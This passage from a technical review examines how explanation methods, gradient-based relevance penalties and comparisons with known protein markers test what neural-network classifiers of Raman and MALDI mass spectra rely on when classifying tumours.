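The gain in stability was modest for the Raman data and large for the reflectance data, whose broad peaks make neighbouring intensities more strongly correlated. Accuracy fell slightly for random forests but more for support vector classifiers, which dropped from 75.7% to 68.1% on the Raman data. Higher stability also doesn't mean that the explanations are more correct, because explanations built from the same ten patterns tend to look alike even if the components' scores differ somewhat. SHAPCA also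 can't explain a network already trained on raw spectra, because it trains its classifier on components.

*Spectral Model Explainer* (Ribeiro, Melquiades and colleagues, 2026) presents SMX, a method that works with an existing classifier. Experts define zones around known chemical signals. SMX replaces a zone with its median values in the training data, measures the average change in the predicted probabilities and divides that change by the number of intensities in the zone. The division stops wide zones from ranking highly merely because of their width, but it also lowers the score of a zone that contains one important peak and a lot of background. The evidence comes from X-ray fluorescence and gamma-ray spectra of materials such as soil, milk and banknotes, so the method's value for tissue is still uncertain.

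### SpecReX on simulated spectra

With real tumours, nobody knows exactly which peaks an explanation should contain. Blake, Kelly and colleagues therefore tested their method, SpecReX, on simulated Raman spectra in which they had planted the differences between the classes.

SpecReX divides a spectrum at random positions, keeps one part and interpolates across the rest, adding a little noise for realism. If the network still gives the original classification, the part it kept was sufficient. SpecReX then divides the smallest sufficient part again, and continues until the classification changes or the pieces become too small. Many repetitions produce a map that gives each position a responsibility between 0 and 1. Removing a peak to see whether the output changes tests whether the peak is necessary, not whether it is sufficient. In the network that computes max(A, C) − B, either marker peak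 could be sufficient although neither is necessary.

Each simulated spectrum had a smooth random background, Gaussian peaks and noise. There were 10,000 training spectra per class and 500 for testing, at three levels of difficulty:

- **One peak.** Class 0 had a peak at 250 cm⁻¹ and class 1 had one at 750 cm⁻¹. Both also had an irrelevant peak at a random position.
- **Two peaks.** Class 0 had peaks at 250 and 750 cm⁻¹, and class 1 had them at 150 and 650 cm⁻¹ (one caption gives 750 for the last). The network needed both peaks to identify a class, and there was again an irrelevant peak.
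- **Eighteen peaks.** Only one peak in each class was distinctive, at 370 cm⁻¹ for class 0 and 1100 cm⁻¹ for class 1, and there was more noise.

A third class contained spectra that lacked one or all of the distinctive peaks, so the networks had to learn those peaks rather than some side effect. The networks combined convolutional layers with layers designed for sequences. They classified the two-peak data perfectly and reached about 83% on the other two datasets.

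Blake and colleagues then counted the peaks in each explanation and compared SpecReX with three versions of SHAP. KernelSHAP fits a linear model to the outputs for sampled combinations of inputs, while GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT SHAP use backward passes through the network. The averages for class 0 and class 1 were:

| Dataset | Distinctive peaks | SpecReX | KernelSHAP | GradientSHAP | DeepLIFT SHAP |
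|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One peak | 1 | 2.2 / 1.8 | 284.8 / 282.6 | 281.9 / 280.6 | 276.5 / 277.4 |
| Two peaks | 2 | 22.6 / 5.5 | 281.5 / 282.6 | 281.4 / 281.1 | 279.4 / 279.0 |
| Eighteen peaks | 1 | 1.1 / 10.7 | 600.6 / 599.3 | 582.1 / 581.7 | 582.8 / 583.7 |

A spectroscopist could check two peaks by hand but not 280. But the number of peaks returned is a crude measure, because a method that always returned one wrong peak would score almost perfectly. In Blake and colleagues' example spectra, SpecReX highlighted the planted peaks. Some of the SHAP maps also had high values there, surrounded by noise. Smoothing those maps or discarding their small values would have lowered the counts considerably, and SHAP applied to zones would have been a closer competitor. Blake and colleagues didn't test plain gradients, so the results don't show whether SpecReX improves on a sensitivity map.

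SpecReX's worst result, 22.6 peaks when two were enough, came from the dataset that the network classified perfectly, so poor training is an unlikely explanation. In the datasets with 83% accuracy, the planted peaks do distinguish the classes, but the network may have learned to use something else. Blake and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell a network's mistakes from those of the explanation method, and plan to test mixtures of known biomolecules next. The simulations also lack redundancy, since no two distinctive peaks carried the same information.

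### A protocol for one marker peak

Suppose a sensitivity map for lung tumours highlights the cytokeratin 5 peak at m/z 1410.7. The following test would combine the methods above to check whether the network relies on that peak. It uses spectra from patients not in the training data and records both the diagnosis and the difference between the two logits.

The test first changes the peak's whole isotope series, from 1410.7 to about 1413.7, because the height of the first isotope peak can be inferred from the later ones. It then changes the protein's other two series, at 810.4 and 865.4, separately, and finally all three series together. If the output changes only when all three change, the network uses them as substitutes for one another. Other peaks that correlate closely with cytokeratin 5 within each tumour type can then be added to the group, but a response to this larger group no longer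 points to one protein.

**How much to change them.** The researcher estimates the background bₖ under the peak by interpolation and scales only the part above it:

x′ₖ = bₖ + λ(xₖ − bₖ)

A first test with λ = 0.9 and λ = 1.1 checks the sensitivity map by comparing the actual change in f with the predicted change, which is roughly (λ − 1) Σₖ (xₖ − bₖ) ∂f/∂xₖ. The prediction requires the raw gradient for each spectrum, before the scaling and averaging that Behrmann and colleagues used.

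The second test scales the peak to a height typical of the other tumour type. If the median height above background is 12 in squamous tumours and 4 in adenocarcinomas, λ is ⅓ for a squamous tumour and 3 for an adenocarcinoma. These heights occur in real patients, so the result should count for more than the result of removing the peak completely (λ = 0), which may produce a spectrum unlike any in the data.

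Researchers should change the spectrum after normalising it. Many laboratories normalise by dividing each spectrum by its total ion count, the sum of all its intensities. *Computational Mass Spectrometry Imaging in the Era of AI* warns that this can imprint the pattern of abundant ions on weaker ones. If a peak makes up 2% of the total and the researcher removes it before normalisation, every other intensity rises by about 2%, so the test no longer changes only one peak.

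The main controls are peaks that are similar to the marker peak in height and variability but don't come from cytokeratin 5 or correlate closely with it. The researcher should choose them without looking at the map, then change every peak, including the marker, by the same number of its own standard deviations. If the marker were no different from 19 controls, it would have a one in twenty chance of producing the largest response.

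Interpolating across an empty stretch of the same width is a useful second control. If this changes the output, the network is reacting to the editing, perhaps because the interpolated line is smoother than real noise.

Matrix peaks need a separate group. Pertzborn, Arolt and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Class Cancer Subtyping in Salivary Gland Carcinomas with MALDI Imaging*, identified 500 of them by their correlation with the strongest peak of the pure matrix. If the network responds to changes in these peaks, that doesn't count against the marker, because the network may use them only to cancel noise.

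Spots from the same patient are not independent, so the researcher should average their responses before comparing patients. If lowering the cytokeratin 5 peaks shifts the network's predictions for squamous tumours towards adenocarcinoma, and shifts them further than nearly all the controls do, the network relies on the marker. If the shift is no larger than for the controls, the peaks may stand out in the sensitivity map only because their intensity varies so much.

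A large response still doesn't mean that the diagnosis depends on the marker. To test that, the researcher removes all three cytokeratin 5 series from every spectrum and trains several new networks. Hooker and colleagues trained five for each condition. For comparison, the researcher trains the same number of networks on spectra with an equally wide set of control peaks removed instead. If both groups are as accurate as the original network, that network used cytokeratin 5, but the rest of the spectrum contains enough information to replace it.

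## The case for restricting what the classifier can use

Changing a peak and rerunning the network can reveal that it relies on an artefact, but does not stop it from doing so. After finding the implausible pattern in the lung–pancreas map, the Bremen group intervened during training by adding a penalty that makes the network's map sparse. Etmann and colleagues named this method deep relevance regularization. If every bin the network uses adds to the penalty, relying on a broad difference such as a raised baseline increases the penalty more than relying on a few narrow peaks.

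### A penalty on gradient times input

Ordinary training minimises a classification loss C, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Deep relevance regularization adds two terms based on gradient times input, Rₖ = xₖ ∂z/∂xₖ, where z is the logit of the correct class:

C + λ₁ Σₖ |Rₖ| + λ₂ Σₖ Rₖ²

The first sum is the 1-norm of the map and the second is its squared 2-norm. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty. The term "relevance" comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which gives the same scores in a ReLU network. Each training step needs two rounds of differentiation, one to compute the map and another to find how the penalties change with each weight. Classifying a new spectrum takes no longer than before.

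The 1-norm produces zeros because its pull towards zero doesn't weaken as a value shrinks. Suppose the classification loss alone is lowest when the relevance in some bin is a, and changing the relevance to r raises the loss by ½(r − a)². If a is positive, adding the penalty λ|r| moves the best value to a − λ, or to zero if a is smaller than λ. Adding λr² instead moves it to a/(1 + 2λ), which is never zero. With λ = 1, relevances of 5 and 0.5 become 4 and 0 under the 1-norm, but about 1.67 and 0.17 under the squared 2-norm.

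With the 1-norm alone, the selection among peaks that rise and fall together can be arbitrary. If two interchangeable isotope peaks must have a total relevance of 4, the splits (4, 0) and (2, 2) have the same 1-norm. Their sums of squares are 16 and 8, so adding the 2-norm favours the even split. The map then keeps more of the peptide's isotope pattern, which makes the peptide easier to recognise.

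Weight decay, a more common way to simplify a network, penalises the squared weights and affects the map only indirectly. The functions 3 × ReLU(2x) and 0.3 × ReLU(20x) both equal 6x for positive x, so they have identical maps, but their squared weights add up to 13 for the first and about 400 for the second. Also, a convolutional filter slides along the whole spectrum, so shrinking its weights can't single out one m/z value.

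Penalising gradient times input also has drawbacks. The penalty does not apply when a network responds to an absent peak, because R is zero wherever the intensity is zero. It also treats a bin that cancels noise like any other bin. In the earlier example of a marker bin and an empty bin, dropping the empty bin would make the map sparser, but accuracy would fall from 100% to about 69% if the baseline is normally distributed.

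### Breast and ovarian tumours in two laboratories

Etmann and colleagues tested the method on breast carcinomas from 99 patients and ovarian carcinomas from 84, measured in Bremen and Trier. They trained on spectra from one laboratory and tested on those of unseen patients from the other. They used nested cross-validation, in which an outer split sets aside the test patients and an inner split of the remaining patients is used to choose settings such as the penalty's strength.

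| Classifier | Balanced accuracy, single spots | Balanced accuracy, patients |
|---|---|---|
| Network without the penalty | 37.3% | 34.9% |
| Network with the penalty | 77.4% | 80.6% |
| Linear model on selected peaks | 75.5% | 78.8% |

The network without the penalty scored 37.3% on single spots, which is worse than guessing. A network that had memorised noise should score about 50%, so this one had probably learned something that indicated breast cancer in one laboratory and ovarian cancer in the other. For example, the breast tissue could have had the higher baseline in Bremen and the lower one in Trier.

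Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, deliberately produced such a reversal with chest X-rays taken from two views, front-to-back and back-to-front. In the training data, 90% of the pneumonia images came from one view, and in the test data most came from the other. An ordinary network had an AUC of 0.20. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a higher score than a healthy one, so 0.5 is chance. Without the correlation between view and disease, the AUC was 0.76.

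In Etmann and colleagues' study, weight decay did not solve the problem, so not every way of simplifying the network would have achieved the improvement. The maps also changed as intended, from relevance spread broadly along the axis without the penalty to a sparse map with it.

They also compared maps across the laboratories by cosine similarity. A given similarity is stronger evidence of agreement between sparse maps than between broad ones. If two maps each have equal positive peaks at 10 of 200 positions, chosen at random, their expected similarity is 0.05. Two unrelated broad maps with random heights between 0 and 1 at every position would have a similarity of about 0.75.

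### What the second laboratory could not test

The gain of 40 percentage points is strong evidence that the penalty reduced reliance on differences that vary between laboratories. Etmann and colleagues' wider conclusion, that the penalty makes networks robust to confounders, needs more support because the breast and ovarian tumours were still on separate microarrays. If both laboratories cut slices from the same blocks, any difference between the blocks, such as how long the tissue had spent in formalin, would have been present in both sets of measurements. A network could use that difference and still do well in the second laboratory.

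Sparsity doesn't rule out artefacts either. Matrix clusters produce narrow peaks, and incomplete digestion can change the height of a real peptide's peak. The sparse map gives researchers fewer peaks to identify, but Etmann and colleagues did not identify them, so it is unknown whether they come from proteins that differ between breast and ovarian cancer.

The network's lead over the linear model was also small, at 1.9 points for spots and 1.8 for patients. If the test covered each of the 183 patients once, 1.8 points is only about three patients. The experiment is much stronger evidence that the penalty repairs a bad network than that the repaired network outperforms a simple classifier.

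Laboratories can also try to make the spectra more alike. Boskamp, Casadonte and colleagues (2021) did this by normalising the data in *Cross-Normalization of MALDI Mass Spectrometry Imaging Data Improves Site-to-Site Reproducibility*. *Multi-Center Study on Sample Preparation and Feature Selection Effects* compared having each laboratory prepare its own samples for a single instrument with having a central laboratory prepare samples for several instruments. Sample preparation remained a major source of variation, although laboratories that followed a standard protocol could get reproducible results. Such measures complement the penalty, because a network can't use a difference that is no longer in the data.

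### Penalties based on expert knowledge

Etmann and colleagues proposed exempting known markers from the penalty but did not try it. The network could then use the markers freely, while any other peak would have to improve the classification enough to justify its cost. This would bring their method close to that of Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, who penalise gradients only where an expert has marked the input as irrelevant. With Aₖ = 1 for the marked inputs and 0 for the rest, the penalty for one sample is

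λ Σₖ (Aₖ ∂/∂xₖ Σ꜀ log p꜀)²

where p꜀ is the predicted probability of class c. With two classes, the derivative inside the brackets equals (1 − 2p) times the gradient of the logit difference, where p is the probability of the first class. The penalty therefore vanishes at p = 0.5 and grows as the network becomes more confident.

Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images the square's shade depended on the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network was 55% accurate on the test images, compared with 96% on digits without squares. Penalising the gradients at the squares restored accuracy to 96%.

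They also warn that λ is hard to choose when the validation data contain the same confounder as the training data, because a network that stops using the confounder appears to get worse. They recommend raising λ until the penalty and the classification loss are about equally large. With tumour spectra, a researcher who validates on patients from the training laboratory could choose too weak a penalty, even if none of those patients were in the training set.

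An expert can easily mark a grey square for the classifier to ignore. In a mass spectrum, empty stretches and known matrix peaks would be obvious candidates for masking, but a difference in digestion changes peptide peaks that may also carry information about the tumour. A mask along the m/z axis cannot separate the effect of digestion from that of the tumour at the same peak.

Ross and colleagues also offer a method for when nobody knows which inputs to mark. They train a network, penalise the inputs with the largest gradients, train a second network, and repeat. On the digits, one repetition was enough to recover the baseline accuracy. With tumour spectra, the same procedure could produce several networks that rely on different peaks, and a pathologist could compare each network's peaks with known markers.

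In medical images, penalties of this kind have improved results at new hospitals. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, penalised relevance outside the lungs in chest X-rays. Their training images for different diagnoses came from different sources, much as spectra for different diagnoses can come from separate microarrays. They measured performance with macro F1, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of cases found) for each class, then averages over the classes. On images from outside sources, the penalty raised macro F1 from 0.546 to 0.773 for COVID-19 and from 0.566 to 0.738 for tuberculosis. On tuberculosis images from the training sources, the penalised network scored 0.974, slightly below the ordinary network's score of more than 0.985, as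 would be expected if it no longer relied on a shortcut that worked for those sources.

The choice of map made a large difference. Ross and colleagues' penalty reached only 0.550 on the outside COVID-19 images. In a separate test, Bassi and colleagues planted a geometric shape in the background of each X-ray, then changed which diagnosis the shape indicated. The network trained with relevance propagation kept its score of 0.775, while one trained with gradient times input fell from 0.542 to 0.417. These networks had 121 layers, far more than IsotopeNet, so the comparison may not carry over to mass spectra. Still, the results are a reason to test other maps in deep relevance regularization.

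### When the map is the training target

A sparse map is weaker evidence about a network if training rewarded sparsity, because the absence of broad patterns may only mean that the penalty worked. A network trained without the penalty could have learned broad patterns, so their absence is more informative. Exempting known markers from the penalty causes the same problem. If cytokeratin 5 is the only peak the network can use without penalty, we should expect it to be prominent in the map.

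*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) found that maps can improve much more than the classifier's behaviour. The researchers placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added misleading cues that were correlated with the type of clothing. Penalties on the map increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy after the correlation was removed rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures with everything but the clothing removed raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, but it worked less well against a colour tint over the whole picture. The tint was meant to represent differences between measurement sites and is the cue most like a shifted baseline.

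The appearance can change partly because a penalty constrains only one aspect of the network. For example, training could reduce a penalty on one logit by adding the same function to every logit, as Srinivas and Fleuret did, unless the penalty uses the logit difference. The penalty also usually applies only at the training samples, and gradients may be larger nearby. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) extends the penalty to a region around each sample and reports better results than earlier methods, even with expert annotations for only 20% of the training examples.

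Viviano and colleagues compared several training methods and found that maps and generalisation often didn't improve together. In the pneumonia task, one method trained the network to produce similar internal values whether or not the surroundings of the diseased area were scrambled. This raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, but the gradient map's overlap with the diseased area went from 0.10 to 0.08. A penalty on the gradient of the logit difference produced the best overlap, 0.17, but an AUC of only 0.49. They point out that none of these methods is guaranteed to remove a confounder inside the permitted area.

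The penalty can make a sensitivity map look better without changing the network's predictions, but data from a new laboratory can still test whether this has happened. If it had in Etmann and colleagues' study, the network's accuracy at the second laboratory would have stayed at 37.3%. It rose to 77.4%, so the way the network classifies spectra must have changed. If a researcher uses results from the second laboratory to choose λ, however, the final test needs data from a third. Accuracy at a new site also doesn't identify the peaks responsible, so the researcher would still have to change the marker peaks and measure the network's response.

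### Simple models as an alternative

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that high-stakes decisions should use models people can understand directly instead of black-box models with separate explanations. Rudin's reason is that a saliency map can show which parts of the input a network uses, but not how it uses them. When data has meaningful features, simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the models helped the researchers find faults in the data, which improved performance more than changing the algorithm did.

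A short list of picked peaks counts as a set of meaningful features in this sense, unlike the 27,000 intensities of a raw spectrum. The two-laboratory study supports Rudin's view, since the linear model came within two points of the penalised network. Kriegsmann and colleagues' random forest, which needed only eight peaks, also supports it. The main counterexample is IsotopeNet's large lead on the lung–pancreas task, though it may have exploited an artefact there.

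A linear model can exploit artefacts and suppressor variables too. But its weights are the same for every spectrum and describe the whole calculation, so a researcher doesn't have to check whether a map has missed a saturated response. For telling breast from ovarian tumours, that seems worth more than the network's two-point lead. A network would need a clearer advantage, preferably in a third laboratory and on microarrays that contain both tumour types, to justify the extra work of finding out what it relies on.

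## Whether a match with a known marker is strong evidence

A sensitivity map that peaks at the mass of a known marker does not by itself show that the classifier uses that protein. A different molecule could produce the peak, and the map of almost any accurate classifier might have peaked there. Both problems affect the best-known example, the lung tumour map of Behrmann and colleagues, which peaks at the masses of cytokeratins 5, 7 and 15 and of HSP27.

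### From a mass to a protein

Behrmann and colleagues took the names of these proteins from an earlier study. In *Reliable entity subtyping in non-small cell lung cancer* (2016), Kriegsmann, Casadonte and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 110 adenocarcinomas and 98 squamous cell carcinomas. It agreed with the pathologists' diagnosis on 117 of another 118 tumours. They then used MS/MS to identify selected proteins that differed between the tumour types, and checked them with antibody stains. Behrmann and colleagues compared the peaks in their map with the masses from that study.

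The strength of this evidence depends on the accuracy of the masses, which chemists give in parts per million (ppm). At m/z 1400, an error of 50 ppm is 0.07 daltons and an error of 100 ppm is 0.14 daltons. In *Moving translational mass spectrometry imaging towards transparent and reproducible data analyses*, Föll, Volkmann and colleagues (2022) matched peaks from bladder tumours to a catalogue of peptides and found errors of up to 65 ppm, even after recalibrating the spectra. They accepted matches within 200 ppm, or 0.28 daltons at m/z 1400. The map's precision is also limited, because the bins in Behrmann and colleagues' spectra are about 0.15 daltons wide on average.

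Even these small errors matter because peptides consist of the same few elements, so those with the same whole-number mass tend to have similar decimals as well. A window of 0.14 daltons on either side of a typical peptide mass includes most of the peptides with that whole-number mass. At this accuracy, the position of a peak gives little more than its whole-number mass.

Kriegsmann and colleagues (2020) list cytokeratin 7 and cytokeratin 6A as candidates for the peak at m/z 1406.7. Cytokeratin 7 is more common in adenocarcinomas, whereas cytokeratin 6A is associated with squamous tumours. The map's value at this peak is positive, which favours adenocarcinoma, as expected if the peak comes from cytokeratin 7. If it comes from cytokeratin 6A, the network is treating a squamous marker as a sign of adenocarcinoma, perhaps because it subtracts the peak to cancel noise in another peak.

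The intensities favour cytokeratin 7. In the 2020 data, the median intensity at m/z 1406.7 was 1.32 in adenocarcinomas and 0.97 in squamous tumours. Another peak that Kriegsmann and colleagues attribute to cytokeratin 7, at m/z 1104.6, was also higher in adenocarcinomas (1.85 against 1.51).

The masses support the same conclusion. Föll and colleagues list a cytokeratin 7 peptide at m/z 1406.71 and a cytokeratin 6A peptide at 1407.71. These values differ by about 700 ppm, which is too much for an ordinary calibration error to explain. But the cytokeratin 6A peptide has a mass of 1406.70 without the proton that gives it its charge. If Kriegsmann and colleagues meant this peptide, the second candidate may come from comparing an uncharged mass with an m/z value.

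Cytokeratin 6A could still affect the neighbouring peak, because its first isotope peak coincides with the second isotope peak of cytokeratin 7. Föll and colleagues warn that their peak at 1407.69 may be only the cytokeratin 7 isotope. With cytokeratin 7 alone, the peak at 1407.7 should be roughly 70% as high as the one at 1406.7. A clearly higher ratio in squamous tumours would suggest that cytokeratin 6A contributes.

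The peak at m/z 1410.7 is also ambiguous, but this matters less because both candidate peptides come from the same protein, cytokeratin 5. In *MALDI Mass Spectrometry Imaging Reveals Decreased CK5 Levels*, Zhang, Arentz and colleagues (2016) studied cancer of the vulva and matched this peak to two peptides whose masses differ by only 0.009 daltons (about 6.5 ppm). Five other peaks in their data also matched cytokeratin 5 peptides, and antibody staining confirmed that the protein was less abundant in the carcinomas than in the lesions that precede them.

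But one of the two peptides ends in two lysines, and trypsin cuts after lysine. This peptide is therefore a product of incomplete digestion, and the height of its peak may depend partly on how well the trypsin worked. A network could respond to a correctly identified marker peak and still be detecting a difference in sample preparation.

Most peaks have weaker identifications than these. Of the 123 peaks that Föll and colleagues' classifiers used, only 16 matched an entry in the catalogue. One of these matched cytokeratin 16, a protein of epithelial cells, although the peak indicated stroma, the connective tissue around a tumour. Föll and colleagues concluded that the match was probably wrong. That judgement is sensible for one peak, but if researchers routinely discard matches whose sign disagrees with known biology, the remaining matches will agree with it whatever the classifier has learned.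 Agreement in sign counts as evidence only if the researcher identified the peak without considering its sign.

MS/MS can also leave a peak's identity uncertain. When the instrument fragments ions directly from the tissue, several peptides of nearly the same mass can break up together and produce a mixed result. *Discovery of Prognostic Markers for Early-Stage High-Grade Serous Ovarian Cancer by Maldi-Imaging* reports this problem and describes how to avoid it by extracting peptides from neighbouring slices and separating them by liquid chromatography before fragmenting them. Høiem, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *An optimized MALDI MSI protocol for spatial detection of tryptic peptides*, used a similar procedure on prostate tissue and accepted a match only if an additional high-resolution measurement agreed with the theoretical mass to within 5 ppm. Even so, the peaks of most interest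 may remain unidentified. In *Use of tryptic peptide MALDI mass spectrometry imaging*, a study of colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver, the two peaks that were significantly higher in tumour than in stroma matched none of the sequenced peptides.

Even when a peptide is correctly identified, its level can change differently from that of its protein. *MALDI-MSI Profiling of Effusion Cytology Cell Blocks Distinguishes High-Grade Serous Ovarian Carcinoma* reports four peaks that were higher in ovarian cancer than in benign samples. After MS/MS analysis, only one of them, from complement C3, still showed an increase at the protein level. It is therefore safer to conclude from a map that the classifier uses a peptide than that it uses the protein, unless several of the protein's peptides change together.

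### Markers found in the same spectra

Behrmann and colleagues mention that Kriegsmann and colleagues had already used the same lung data in a 2016 study. This makes some of the matches partly circular. The 2016 study reported cytokeratin 15 and HSP27 because these proteins differed between the two tumour types in that tissue. A network trained on the same data to separate the same tumour types should respond to the same differences, including any that arose by chance or from the measurement.

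The antibody stains make the argument less circular. Uneven matrix coating can't affect a stain, so a difference that appears in both the stains and the spectra is unlikely to be an artefact of mass spectrometry. But if the stains came from the same tumours as the spectra, they can't rule out a chance difference between the two groups of patients.

The matches with cytokeratins 5 and 7 are stronger evidence because pathologists already knew how these proteins differ between the two cancers. A pathologist could have predicted both peaks and their signs before seeing the map. Some doubt remains because pathologists may have used cytokeratin 5/6 to label these tumours. Behrmann and colleagues mention additional antibody stains but don't name the antibodies.

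The larger study of 2020 offers a partial test on other patients.

| Map peak (m/z) | Protein | Well established by staining before 2016 | Among the top eight peaks of Kriegsmann and colleagues' 2020 random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1406.6 | cytokeratin 7 (probably) | yes | yes, third |
| 1410.7 | cytokeratin 5 | yes | yes, first |
| 1821.8 and 1877.8 | cytokeratin 15 | no | no |
| 1905.9 | HSP27 | no | no |

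The peaks available to the forest extended to m/z 2728, so the mass range doesn't explain why cytokeratin 15 and HSP27 are missing. Both proteins may still differ between the tumour types, since a forest can leave out a useful peak if others carry the same information. The 2020 study is also not fully independent. It used a newer instrument, but its 939 tumours came from the same Heidelberg hospital, and the researchers describe it as an expansion of their earlier work.

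Later publications can make the support for a marker look broader than it is. The review *Multiplex Tissue Imaging* lists cytokeratin 5/6, cytokeratin 15 and HSP27 as typical of squamous tumours and cytokeratin 7 as typical of adenocarcinomas. It attributes these findings to protein imaging combined with linear discriminant analysis, the method of the 2016 study. A researcher who checked a map against the review could easily be checking it against the same tissue again.

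Peaks missing from the map also matter. The random forest ranked two other cytokeratin 5 peaks, at m/z 810.4 and 865.4, second and fourth. Behrmann and colleagues don't mention either peak, and they describe the sensitivities as concentrated between m/z 1000 and 2000. If two peaks from cytokeratin 15 strengthen the case for that protein, the lack of a second peak from cytokeratin 5 should weaken the case for cytokeratin 5, but only a little, because the peak at m/z 1410.7 may have been enough for the network.

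### How many matches to expect by chance

A simple model shows how much depends on the choice of markers. Suppose the relevant part of the spectrum has 1,000 whole-number positions, and the map has prominent peaks at 100 of them. If these peaks were scattered at random, a given marker would coincide with one of them with a probability of 0.1. The probability that five markers named in advance would all match is

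0.1⁵ = 0.00001

Now suppose the researcher instead compares the map with a catalogue of 50 markers and reports the matches. A random map would match 50 × 0.1 = 5 markers on average, and would match at least five about 57% of the time. In both cases, the published result would be a list of five peaks labelled with protein names.

The comparison in the lung study falls somewhere between the two. Kriegsmann and colleagues' 2016 classifier used 339 m/z values. If a match with any of these had counted, a random map would have been expected to produce about 34 matches. Only the peaks with identified proteins could count as known markers, so the list of possible matches was much shorter, but nobody fixed that list before looking at the map.

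A broader definition of a match also makes chance matches more likely. A peptide's isotope series covers about four whole-number positions. If each of the 100 prominent peaks is the tallest in a separate series, and a marker can match any peak in that series, up to 400 of the 1,000 positions count as matches. The probability that all five markers match by chance can then rise from 0.00001 to about 0.01.

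It is fairer to restrict the calculation to cytokeratins 5 and 7, which a pathologist would have named in advance, and to require the correct sign. If half of the random peaks are positive and half negative, each marker peak has a probability of 0.05 of matching with the right sign. But the researcher has several chances with each protein. In the 2020 data, cytokeratin 5 has three peaks and cytokeratin 7 probably has two. The probability that each protein gets at least one correct match is

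(1 − 0.95³) × (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.014

So a random map would do this well about once in 70 attempts. That is still reasonable evidence against a random map, but it is more than a thousand times weaker than in the first calculation.

### Any accurate classifier as the alternative

Few people would have expected an accurate network's map to be random. A classifier has to respond to some difference between adenocarcinomas and squamous tumours to separate them, and the cytokeratin 5 peak is one of the largest differences in the spectrum (a median height of 2.59 in squamous tumours against 1.39 in adenocarcinomas). The linear classifier of 2016 and the random forest of 2020 both led researchers to this protein. A network's map could therefore have a prominent peak there even if most of the network's accuracy came from other signals or an artefact.

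The useful comparison is between two kinds of accurate network. One gets much of its accuracy from cytokeratin 5 (call this hypothesis R, for reliance). The other gets most of its accuracy elsewhere (hypothesis E). The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a match is under each hypothesis:

likelihood ratio = P(match | R) / P(match | E)

The odds of R after seeing the map are the odds before seeing it multiplied by this ratio. Suppose 90% of type R networks have a prominent peak at m/z 1410.7. If the alternative were a random map, which has a peak there 10% of the time, the ratio would be 9, and even odds would become a probability of 90%. But if the alternative is a type E network, and 60% of those also have the peak, the ratio is only 1.5, and even odds become a probability of 60%.

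These percentages are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend much on the exact values. The more informative a marker is, the more likely every decent classifier is to respond to it, and the less we can learn from a match about any particular network.

With the same numbers, a missing peak would be stronger evidence than a match. The peak would be missing in 10% of type R networks and 40% of type E networks, a ratio of 0.25, so the probability that a network is type R would fall from 50% to 20%. A comparison with known markers is therefore more useful for raising doubts about a classifier than for removing them.

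Several matches would be stronger evidence if they were independent. Five independent matches with a ratio of 1.5 each would give a combined ratio of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. The combined ratio would be about 59,000 if the alternative were a random map. But the five peaks in the lung map come from only four proteins, and three of those are cytokeratins, whose levels may well rise and fall together. The figure of 7.6 is therefore probably too high.

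Researchers could estimate P(match | E) instead of guessing it. They could add a small artificial baseline to every training spectrum of one tumour type, which would let a network classify the spectra without using any protein. They would train twenty networks this way, test them on spectra without the baseline, and keep those whose accuracy collapses. If 60% of the networks they keep still have a prominent cytokeratin 5 peak in their maps, a match is about as weak as evidence as it was in the example. If only 5% do, the ratio is 18 and a match is strong evidence. The paper that published the lung map does not report such an experiment.

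Removing the cytokeratin 5 peaks and measuring the loss of accuracy would distinguish R from E much more directly. The researcher could then use the match more modestly, to choose which peaks to remove first.

### The peaks near m/z 836 and 852

The lung–pancreas map has the reverse problem. Some of its most prominent peaks, at m/z 836.5, 852.4 and 868.5, have no known protein to match. According to Behrmann and colleagues, Boskamp and colleagues had already found these three values discriminative in 2016, but no identification was available. That earlier finding came from the same spectra, so it doesn't add independent evidence.

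Similar peaks appear in a separate dataset. Jensen and colleagues trained a network to recognise ampullary cancer, and its influential values included m/z 836.99 and 852.97. These are 16.0 units apart, about the same spacing as the first two peaks in the lung–pancreas map, but each is 0.5 to 0.6 units higher than its counterpart there. At this mass, half a unit is about 590 ppm, far outside the usual tolerance.

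A calibration offset could explain the difference. The peptides in Föll and colleagues' list between m/z 890 and 990 have decimals between .45 and .54, so few peptides should have values such as 836.99 or 852.97. Two other influential values in the ampullary study, 945.11 and 1106.22, are also about 0.6 above listed peptides from histone H2A (944.54) and collagen (1105.58). Jensen and colleagues aligned their scans by shifting each one up to 0.8 units, which makes the scans agree with each other but doesn't guarantee that the common scale is correct.

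So the peaks near 836 and 852 may well be the same in both studies. But an offset of about 0.4 in the other direction would also move all four values to plausible peptide masses. The peaks would then be one unit higher than those in the lung–pancreas map, and could be different peptides or the second isotope peaks of the same ones.

The third peak has a closer counterpart at m/z 868.47, within 0.03 of its position in the lung–pancreas map. This was the peak that most strongly indicated stroma when Föll and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish bladder tumours from the surrounding stroma. It had no match in their catalogue, but it is unlikely to be a common contaminant because they had already removed known matrix and trypsin peaks from their data.

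Stroma is rich in collagen, and collagen often produces peaks with this spacing. *Heterogeneity in proline hydroxylation of fibrillar collagens observed by mass spectrometry* describes clusters of peaks 16 units apart in digested collagen, which arise because some copies of a peptide carry more hydroxyl groups than others. Collagen is therefore a better guess for the three peaks than it was from the spacing alone, but none of the tumour studies assigns them to it. According to the same paper, a simple MALDI spectrum can't identify such peptides, and Jensen and colleagues leave MS/MS identification to future work.

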